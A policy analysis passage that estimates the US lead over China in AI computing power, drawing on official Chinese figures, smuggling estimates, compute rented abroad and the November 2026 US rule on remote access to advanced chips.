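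ChinaTalk's projections for 2026 show another limit of the method. If inference in China grew fivefold, in line with the world trend, and the share of chips in use stayed the same, China would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Chinese designers were likely to make only 1.1 million to 1.3 million in 2026, and smuggling and renting could not plausibly supply the rest. That growth would have to come largely from using chips more fully and making models more efficient.

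### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for what it calls intelligent computing power. Gao (2026) reports in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, that it was 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision at the end of 2025. A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an H100 does about one at 16 bits, so the official total is about 1.6 million H100e.

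The announced total is 12% below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, and it implies a lead of about 9 to 1 for the five American companies. It should exclude chips rented abroad, because it describes facilities in China. The two figures are closer than one might expect, given how little the announcement reveals. It has no breakdown by chip, so readers can't tell how much of the total is old or slow chips, or whether owners report smuggled ones.

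The category is broad. *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, separates intelligent computing from general computing and supercomputing, and describes services that pool different kinds of AI processor. Its definition does not limit intelligent computing to chips that can train a large model. Some owners may also report sparse speeds, which would double their totals.

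The official figures have also grown suspiciously fast. CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025) put the total at 788 exaFLOP/s in June 2025, so it doubled in the second half of the year. The number of data-centre racks in use for all kinds of computing rose by only 27% over the same period. According to Gu (2025), IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast 1,037 exaFLOP/s for the end of the year, a third less than the official figure.

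An increase of 800 exaFLOP/s is about 800,000 H100e in half a year. Huawei's entire output for 2025 was only about 550,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling that year was 312,000. Data centres may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, including H20s from before the April ban. Officials may also have started counting facilities they had missed, or the chip tallies may be too low. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the doubling isn't a reliable measure of how fast China obtains chips.

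Growth continued in 2026. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s for the end of March. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of a state data institute as putting the total at 2,400 exaFLOP/s by the end of June, which would be 2.4 million H100e. Official totals are not always comparable, because they can use different units. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gave a total of 280 exaFLOP/s for 2024, but at 32-bit precision and for computing power in general, so comparing it with the 1,590 exaFLOP/s for 2025 would misleadingly suggest almost sixfold growth in a year.

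Even the government can directly observe only part of the total. Its national monitoring system tracked 857,000 petaFLOP/s in December 2025, or 54% of the year-end figure, according to Gao's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025). The state can assign only 110,000 petaFLOP/s to users, equivalent to about 110,000 H100s, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Beijing therefore couldn't just gather the national total for one large project. The government also counted 42 clusters with 10,000 chips. At that size, they would hold 420,000 chips in total, about a tenth of the 4.4 million in ChinaTalk's tally.

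### Spending and electricity as checks

Companies publish more about their spending than about their chips. *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, puts Chinese AI investment at 15% to 20% of the American level. The firm expects Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, compared with about $800 billion for data centres in the US, which is 5.8 times as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a lower American figure of $670 billion, which covers only the biggest technology companies and is 4.8 times the Chinese figure.

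Those ratios are close to the 5 or 6 to 1 from ChinaTalk's tally, but investment in 2026 pays for new capacity, so it belongs with the flow estimates. China also gets less compute for its money when it buys Chinese chips. IFP's price comparison implies that a dollar buys about 1.9 times as much 8-bit speed when spent on Nvidia's latest generation as on Huawei's 910C. If all the Chinese spending went on Huawei chips, a 5.8-to-1 lead in spending would become an 11-to-1 lead in new compute. The real figure should be between the two, because Chinese companies also buy Nvidia chips, including for data centres abroad.

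Low spending can be a result of having few chips as well as a cause. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because the company had trouble obtaining AI chips. The spending data rules out a Chinese total many times larger than the chip tallies suggest, because that would have required more spending than the data shows. But the data can't be used to determine whether the US lead is 6 to 1 or 10 to 1.

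Electricity use is a weaker check. The chips in Epoch AI's January count of 15 million H100e draw just over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI says a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. Colossus is close to that, at 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

The same conversion fails for Huawei's CloudMatrix, which needs 2.3 times the energy for the same arithmetic. An analyst who estimated a Huawei data centre's compute from its power supply, assuming it was as efficient as an American one, would overestimate its compute more than twofold. Identifying the chips gives a better estimate for single sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.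 That 14-to-1 gap is between two sites, though, so it is weak evidence about the national totals.

### Why the lead in installed chips is smaller than the lead in new ones

On IFP's October 2025 numbers, a year of 31-to-1 additions would raise a fivefold lead in installed chips only to about 9.5 to 1. The year-end stock ratio stays that low because it is an average of the ratio at the start and the ratio of that year's additions. The weights are shares of China's compute, because China's compute is the denominator:

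new stock ratio = old stock ratio × (China's old compute ÷ its new total) + flow ratio × (China's additions ÷ its new total)

When China adds less computing power, the flow ratio rises but counts for less in the average. If China had added nothing in 2026, the flow ratio would have been infinite, but the stock ratio would have remained finite because China would still have had its existing chips.

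Rough numbers for 2026 show the size of the effect. The five American companies started the year with 14.2 million H100e, and China had 1.8 million inside the country, a ratio of 7.8 to 1. IFP's production forecast implies that US buyers would gain about 16 million H100e during the year, if its range is taken at the midpoint. Chinese designers were likely to make about 1.2 million:

Flow: 16 million ÷ 1.2 million ≈ 13 to 1

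Stock: (14.2 million + 16 million) ÷ (1.8 million + 1.2 million) ≈ 10 to 1

The flow ratio here is 13 instead of 31 because it uses 8-bit speed and the newer, higher estimates of Chinese production. If China had added no compute that year, the year-end stock ratio would have been about 17.

Counting smuggled chips brings the two ratios closer together. If smugglers brought in as much compute in 2026 as ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, China's additions would rise to 1.5 million H100e. The US lead would then fall to about 10.6 to 1 in compute added during 2026 and about 9 to 1 in compute installed by the end of the year. IFP's ratio of 31 to 1 leaves out smuggled chips, yet in ChinaTalk's tally Chinese-designed chips provide only half of the compute inside China and a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use. Including the million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, and assuming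 that amount does not grow during 2026, would lower the year-end lead from about 9 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

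## Estimating the chips smuggled into China

Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the compute inside China in ChinaTalk's tally, and have the widest range of any part of it. Official records show almost none of them. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that searches trade and company records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 chips for $1.7 million over about half a year. At that price, roughly $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would have held about 440 chips, whereas the main estimates of smuggling are in the hundreds of thousands.

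Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the total from scattered evidence. They give each unknown a range of plausible values. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The middle result is the median estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% range. The accuracy of the results depends on the ranges the analysts chose.

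The most detailed study of this kind is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It covers restricted chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025, and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that is generally legal. One of its two models starts from chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains outside China, and the other starts from the market for banned chips inside the country. Nearly every smuggled chip should leave a legitimate supply chain and then pass through that market, so the two models should give roughly the same total.

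### Starting from alleged diversions

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that compute. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, most of it to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could later find in Megaspeed's data centres.

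Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers got there, although other passages imply that most of the rest did too. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived. The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker, so Epoch AI's estimate ranges from none to all of the 50,000 chips.

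A simplified version of the calculation takes the middle of each range and assumes that all the chips in the smaller cases arrived:

| Case | Alleged (H100e) | Share that reached China | Reached China (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Epoch AI also makes a general allowance for inaccurate reports, with a median accuracy of 80%. That leaves 153,000 H100e of detected smuggling. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median for this is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%:

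153,000 ÷ 10% ≈ 1.5 million H100e

153,000 ÷ 25% ≈ 610,000 H100e

153,000 ÷ 80% ≈ 190,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone reproduces nearly all of that range, so the model's uncertainty is mostly about how much smuggling goes undetected. A note in the study puts the top of the detection range at 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the lowest of the three results to about 250,000.

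No direct evidence supports the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching repeat offenders also exposes their earlier deals. The rate could be higher still, since very large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones and may account for most of the smuggled chips.

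A fixed detection rate also makes the model's estimate too sensitive to new allegations. At 25% detection and 80% accuracy, every 10,000 H100e of newly alleged smuggling adds 32,000 H100e to the total. But a new case means that investigators have found more of the smuggling than analysts thought, so the detection rate should rise as well.

### Starting from resellers

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers look for customers fairly openly and journalists can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

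Epoch AI's second model multiplies the number of dealers by how many chips each sells. For 2024 it uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. It then adjusts for chips that end users import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the total. The ranges are so wide that their midpoints make sense only on a multiplicative scale, where the middle of 38 and 150 is about 75 and the middle of 204 and 12,000 is about 1,560:

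75 dealers × 1,560 chips ≈ 118,000 chips

118,000 ÷ 82% ≈ 144,000 chips in 2024

For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 dealers because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July, when the US ban on the H20 pushed buyers toward the black market. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips were sold in China in those months, nearly $400 million of them by one company. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100e.

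The reseller model gives a total of about 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The top of the range is high because some simulation runs combine many dealers with very large sales per dealer.

### Combining the two models

Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to the reseller model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's estimate, even though Epoch AI gave the diversion model more weight, because it averaged the individual simulation results instead of the two medians. Both models produce a few very large totals, which pull their means above their medians, and averaging the results moves the combined median toward those means.

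Averaging also narrows the range, because a high result from one model is often averaged with a low result from the other. That is justified if the two models' errors are independent, but the models share some evidence. For example, the chips in the Financial Times investigation may include some of those in the Supermicro indictment. The narrower range also assumes that both models are roughly right. If only one is right, and we don't know which, the range is about 200,000 to 2 million.

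Epoch AI says it is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. The diversion model doesn't support that much confidence, since its range starts at 180,000. In the last section's calculation, the US lead was about 9 to 1 at the low end of Epoch AI's combined range and about 5 to 1 at the high end.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

The first model of this kind came from CNAS (2025), in a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk later added an estimate for 2025 to reach its total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI compared the results with its own:

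| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range, both years | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

The first column's two H100e figures add up to only 415,000, because ChinaTalk counted each of the roughly 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100. In the CNAS model, about a third of those chips were A100s, which are less than a third as fast as H100s. Epoch AI's totals are higher because it estimates that more chips were smuggled in both years and that they were faster. It assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

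The three estimates fit within each other's ranges, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and modelled its 2025 simulation on CNAS's. Epoch AI's reseller model uses CNAS's number of dealers for 2024 and most of its assumptions about sales per dealer, which is why the simple calculation above is so close to CNAS's 140,000. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion model is the only substantial part of these estimates that doesn't rely on CNAS, and its median of 530,000 is between ChinaTalk's total and Epoch AI's combined figure.

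According to ChinaTalk, every new piece of data can drastically change the estimate. Before news of the Supermicro indictment, its simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. ChinaTalk then raised the lower limit on smuggling to account for the case, and the median rose by 30% to 312,000. The increase reflects new information about smuggling that had already happened. Raising the lower limit removes the smallest totals from the simulation, which raises the median even if the largest totals stay the same.

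### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

The highest public estimate is SemiAnalysis's, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) first published it in November in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, and Nanos and colleagues repeated it on 4 December. It excludes the chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export rules.

Converting gigawatts to H100e requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses. The Colossus data centre uses about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is a reasonable figure for H100s. Nvidia's NVL72 system uses about 2 kilowatts for each of its Blackwells. The 1.5 gigawatts would then be:

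- 1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s;
- 1.9 million H100e if they were all Blackwells;
- 1.5 million H100e if half were H100s and half were Blackwells.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the same 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies 1 kilowatt per chip. One kilowatt is probably too low if the 1.5 gigawatts includes servers and cooling. Grunewald (2026) wrote in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the Supermicro servers would need more than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI counts 80,000 chips in that case, so each would need more than 1.25 kilowatts.

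An estimate of 1.5 million H100e is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but that range covers a shorter period, ending in December 2025. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, its median estimate would reach about 1.1 million by mid-November 2026, and the top of its range about 2 million. SemiAnalysis's figure is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's study for any of the three chip mixes, but it suggests that the true total is in the upper half of the range unless most of the chips were H100s.

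The 1.5-gigawatt estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's proprietary model of where AI chips go, so outsiders can't easily check it. Nanos and colleagues write that they have consistently seen far more Nvidia chips leave the factories than turn up in data centres outside China. An estimate based on that difference would also count chips in warehouses and in any data centres outside China that SemiAnalysis had missed.

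Nanos and colleagues also cite public trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the difference arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country appears only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that the export rules don't cover, but the average server that came through Malaysia or Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

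They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the Supermicro case's price of about $31,000 per chip, and with the same mix of chips, $11 billion would buy about 350,000 chips, or 620,000 H100e. Black-market prices can be twice as high, which would halve both figures. Licensed H200s could explain a little of the trade, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. The trade data is therefore consistent with smuggling in 2026 at roughly the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, if most of the $11 billion was for restricted chips that went to China.

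### Nvidia's response and the Megaspeed chips

Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When two House committees questioned him under oath on 1 December 2026, he told them that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

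Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but is little help in estimating how much, because his reported answers were mainly about what Nvidia knew. He told the senators that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that it had developed software to help locate its chips. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers don't send chips to China. The House committee's summary says he didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

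The part of Nvidia's response that matters most for the estimates concerns Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Grunewald, and Nvidia initially found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said it had "counted every one". But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

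Huang's account also leaves room for doubt. He told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company didn't seem to want inspectors to look at some of the boxes. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia hardware kept arriving after the cut-off. *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a late November Bloomberg report that linked Megaspeed to a data centre campus in China with smuggled Nvidia chips.

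If Nvidia is right and Megaspeed diverted nothing, the simple calculation based on alleged diversions gives about 430,000 H100e instead of 610,000. If all 50,000 missing chips went to China, it gives about 790,000. A full published count of Megaspeed's chips would narrow the estimate considerably.

A larger allegation appeared after Epoch AI's study. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report relied on two people who know her. If the mix of chips was the same as in the Supermicro case, the shipments would equal about 420,000 H100e. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought, and some may have arrived in 2026. If they all arrived by the end of 2025, and include all of Megaspeed's missing chips but none from the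 other cases, the alleged total would rise from 282,000 to about 590,000 H100e. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI's median for detected and undetected smuggling combined.

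## Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. A ratio includes these chips in China's total only if it is based on who uses them.

In a December 2026 report for IFP, Pilz and Khan project that at the end of 2026 the US will have 11 times as much computing power as China if each chip counts toward the country it is in, and 8.1 times as much if each chip counts toward the country whose companies use it. They estimate that Chinese companies use about 670,000 B300e of computing power outside China, roughly a third of those companies' total.

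These figures are enough to work out approximate totals for both countries, assuming that foreign companies use few of the chips inside China:

| | Chips in the country | Chips its companies use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.7 million B300e | 16.3 million B300e |
| China | 1.3 million B300e | 2.0 million B300e |
| Ratio | 11 | 8.1 |

Counting chips by who uses them also raises the American total, because American companies use many chips abroad. If only the Chinese total changed, the lead would fall to 7.3 to 1.

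### How analysts estimate rented compute

Cloud companies don't publish how much compute their Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. It therefore ran a simulation like the one it used for smuggling, with a range of possible sizes for each known project. The projects included clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, and the Johor cluster affected the result most. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals.

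This gave ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate in the smuggling models, because there is little evidence about what remains hidden. ChinaTalk says the least understood part is how much Chinese companies rent from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing the compute that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers reduces that to about 9 million. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports of what Chinese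 companies rent.

The upper bound of 9 million H100e is the amount available for rent, and Chinese companies can't plausibly be using anything close to it. Added to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, it would give them more than half of the world's AI compute. King thinks they probably rent around 670,000 H100e abroad, if the press reports are accurate.

King calculates that even this amount would increase China's compute by more than 60%. That implies a starting total of at most about 1.1 million H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's count of the chips that Chinese companies own. This total probably excludes smuggled chips. The same rented chips would add 37% to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million H100e.

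The estimates from King and from Pilz and Khan are both 670,000, but in different units. Pilz and Khan's figure equals 1.5 million to 1.7 million H100e, about two and a half times King's. Their estimate is for the end of 2026, while ChinaTalk and King were writing in the spring. If ChinaTalk's median was right at the time, rented compute would have to grow by about half to reach Pilz and Khan's figure by the end of the year. World AI compute has been growing faster than that.

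An error in the rented total would change the 8.1-to-1 ratio considerably. If Pilz and Khan's figure is proportionally as uncertain as ChinaTalk's, Chinese companies could be renting between 390,000 and 1.2 million B300e. The US lead by user would then range from 9.4 to 1 at the low end of that estimate to 6.5 to 1 at the high end.

### Known deals

Only some of the deals come with a chip count. The table converts each B200 or GB300 to 2.5 H100e.

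| User | Provider | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nscale, in Norway | 2,304 B200s | 5,800 |
| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia (planned) | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 38,000 |
| Chinese companies | Megaspeed, in Southeast Asia | about 86,000 of several types | up to 190,000 |

Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, provided 73% of the British neocloud Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filing for a US stock market listing didn't mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer, so an analyst who searched such filings for Chinese names would have missed the deal.

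The Financial Times later found that Nscale had about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Not all of this capacity is in use. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that the deals are at different stages and that Tencent's lease in Indonesia is still a plan.

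The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion in its Japanese deal for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. If Nscale's $3 billion in contracts cost the same per chip and run for as long, they cover roughly 37,500 chips, or 94,000 H100e. That is large for one provider but less than a tenth of ChinaTalk's median.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of one of the largest smuggling allegations, is also a major provider of rented compute. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that it serves Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The table's entry covers the chips that Nvidia first located in Megaspeed's data centres. It assumes that these chips are the same mix as the missing ones and that all of them serve Chinese companies. Some of the missing chips may also have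 been in Southeast Asia all along. If so, they should be counted as rented rather than smuggled, which would raise the US lead by location but not change the lead by user.

The entries in the table total about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of ChinaTalk's median. Much of the rest depends on projects of uncertain size, above all ByteDance's in Malaysia. Besides the Johor cluster with Oracle, ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud. Large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion to expand AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new compute for five to seven years.

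### Whether a rented chip is worth as much as an owned one

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but this objection looks wrong. Training slows down when there are delays between the chips in a run, and in a rented cluster those chips are all in the same place. A developer in Beijing only has to send the data and the program and collect the finished model weeks later, so a fraction of a second's delay makes no difference.

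A reader who replied to ChinaTalk's article suggested that China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. These restrictions would make it harder to train models abroad on what Chinese users write, and probably also to answer those users' queries from there. They matter much less for training on public text or serving customers outside China, so rented chips work well for those purposes but are a poor replacement for the chips that run China's domestic chatbots.

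A rented chip may be better than an owned one in other ways. The clusters in Southeast Asia contain some of Nvidia's newest chips, which have better software and networking than the Ascends inside China. A total in H100e doesn't count that advantage. A legitimate cloud company can also get its chips serviced, whereas Nvidia wouldn't repair a cluster of smuggled chips, according to ChinaTalk.

The main disadvantage of renting is that the chips can be taken away. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that cloud companies can monitor and limit how much computing power each customer uses, because they already measure it for billing. Nobody can do that with a chip that a Chinese company owns in China. A long contract partly protects the customer from the provider, but not from a change in US rules. It makes sense to count a rented chip in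 full when estimating what Chinese developers could train in 2026, but not when estimating how much computing power they will have in 2028.

### The rule of November 2026

Since 2009 the US Commerce Department had held that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that keeps part of that position but gets around it by regulating the chips in the data centre.

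Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese. The data centre's location and nationality don't matter. If it starts serving such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator then needs a licence.

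"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, and ByteDance's 2,304 chips in Norway have about seven times that much computing power. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several networked to operate as one. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected sites, but they would need about 1,350 such sites to replace the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate.

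The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case, so it could still approve some. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next, don't need a licence.

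A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Nscale would therefore need a licence for its Indonesian chips even if Tencent were not a customer. Oracle could send chips to Johor without a licence unless it knew they would give ByteDance more than 12 million TPP for anything other than recommendations.

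### How the rule could change the ratio

If Chinese companies lost all the compute they use abroad, their total in Pilz and Khan's projection would shrink by about a third, and the US lead by user would rise by half:

8.1 × 3/2 ≈ 12 to 1

This is slightly higher than the 11-to-1 lead by location, because American companies would keep the chips they use abroad. If they also took over all the chips Chinese companies gave up, the lead would be about 12.7 to 1. If Chinese companies kept half their rented compute, through licences, the recommender exemption or small contracts, the lead would be 9.7 to 1.

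None of these changes would be complete by the end of 2026, because existing customers have until February. The effect could also be smaller, since Chinese companies may find other ways to get chips. If they replaced everything they lost with smuggled chips, the lead by user would stay at 8.1 to 1, and the lead by location would fall from 11 to 1 to about 7.3 to 1. Buying more chips legally would have a similar effect, but King reports that licences for Nvidia's H200 were capped at 75,000 chips per customer.

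### The case against the rule

That possible shift to smuggling is also a reason to prefer renting. A rented chip stays in a country where the US government has some influence, and the cloud company can see who is using it and switch off their access, whereas the US permanently loses control of a smuggled chip. Heim and Egan recommended a "know your customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. This would give the US government the information that ChinaTalk and King had to guess at, and let it block particular customers, such as the Chinese military, without banning rentals altogether. But the scheme would do little to preserve the US lead in compute as long as everyone else could still rent legally. The strength of the argument for renting depends on whether smugglers could replace hundreds of thousands of rented chips, and the range of smuggling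 estimates is too wide to settle that.

The legal objection concerns companies that built data centres on the understanding that they could rent to Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, several of the rule's claims about the legal status of such deployments before November 2026 are "contestable". Nscale needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland and may not get one, according to Faisal's *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026). If the service has to end, the Australian bank Macquarie can demand early repayment of a $332 million loan, according to 中财网's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026). Nscale says demand is strong enough for it to find other customers, which is believable given the shortage of chips.

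Others may object that the rule leaves too much out. The recommender exemption covers a main business of ByteDance and an important one for Alibaba, and the same chips that rank videos can train a language model. Enforcing the exemption would require checking what the chips are doing, not just who rents them. Because the rule applies to exports, it doesn't appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. It also probably doesn't stop non-Chinese companies from running Chinese models on their own chips, which neither of Pilz and Khan's ratios would count toward China. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps those models spread.

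Congress could close some of these gaps. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, has passed the House but not the Senate. It would give the Commerce Department authority over foreign access to controlled technology through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The department could then regulate the rentals themselves, including those from data centres in the United States. Tang reports that senators have also proposed bills to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and to have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

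## The gap between leading companies and its effect on their models

The national ratios of 8.1 to 1 and 11 to 1 cover every company and government office that uses AI chips. Since each leading model comes from a single company, Pilz and Khan also compared companies in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. They estimate that the top five US developers have an average of 1.37 million B300e each and the top five Chinese developers an average of 130,000, a ratio of about 10 to 1. Yet most measurements put the best Chinese models less than a year behind the best American ones.

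### What the company estimates show

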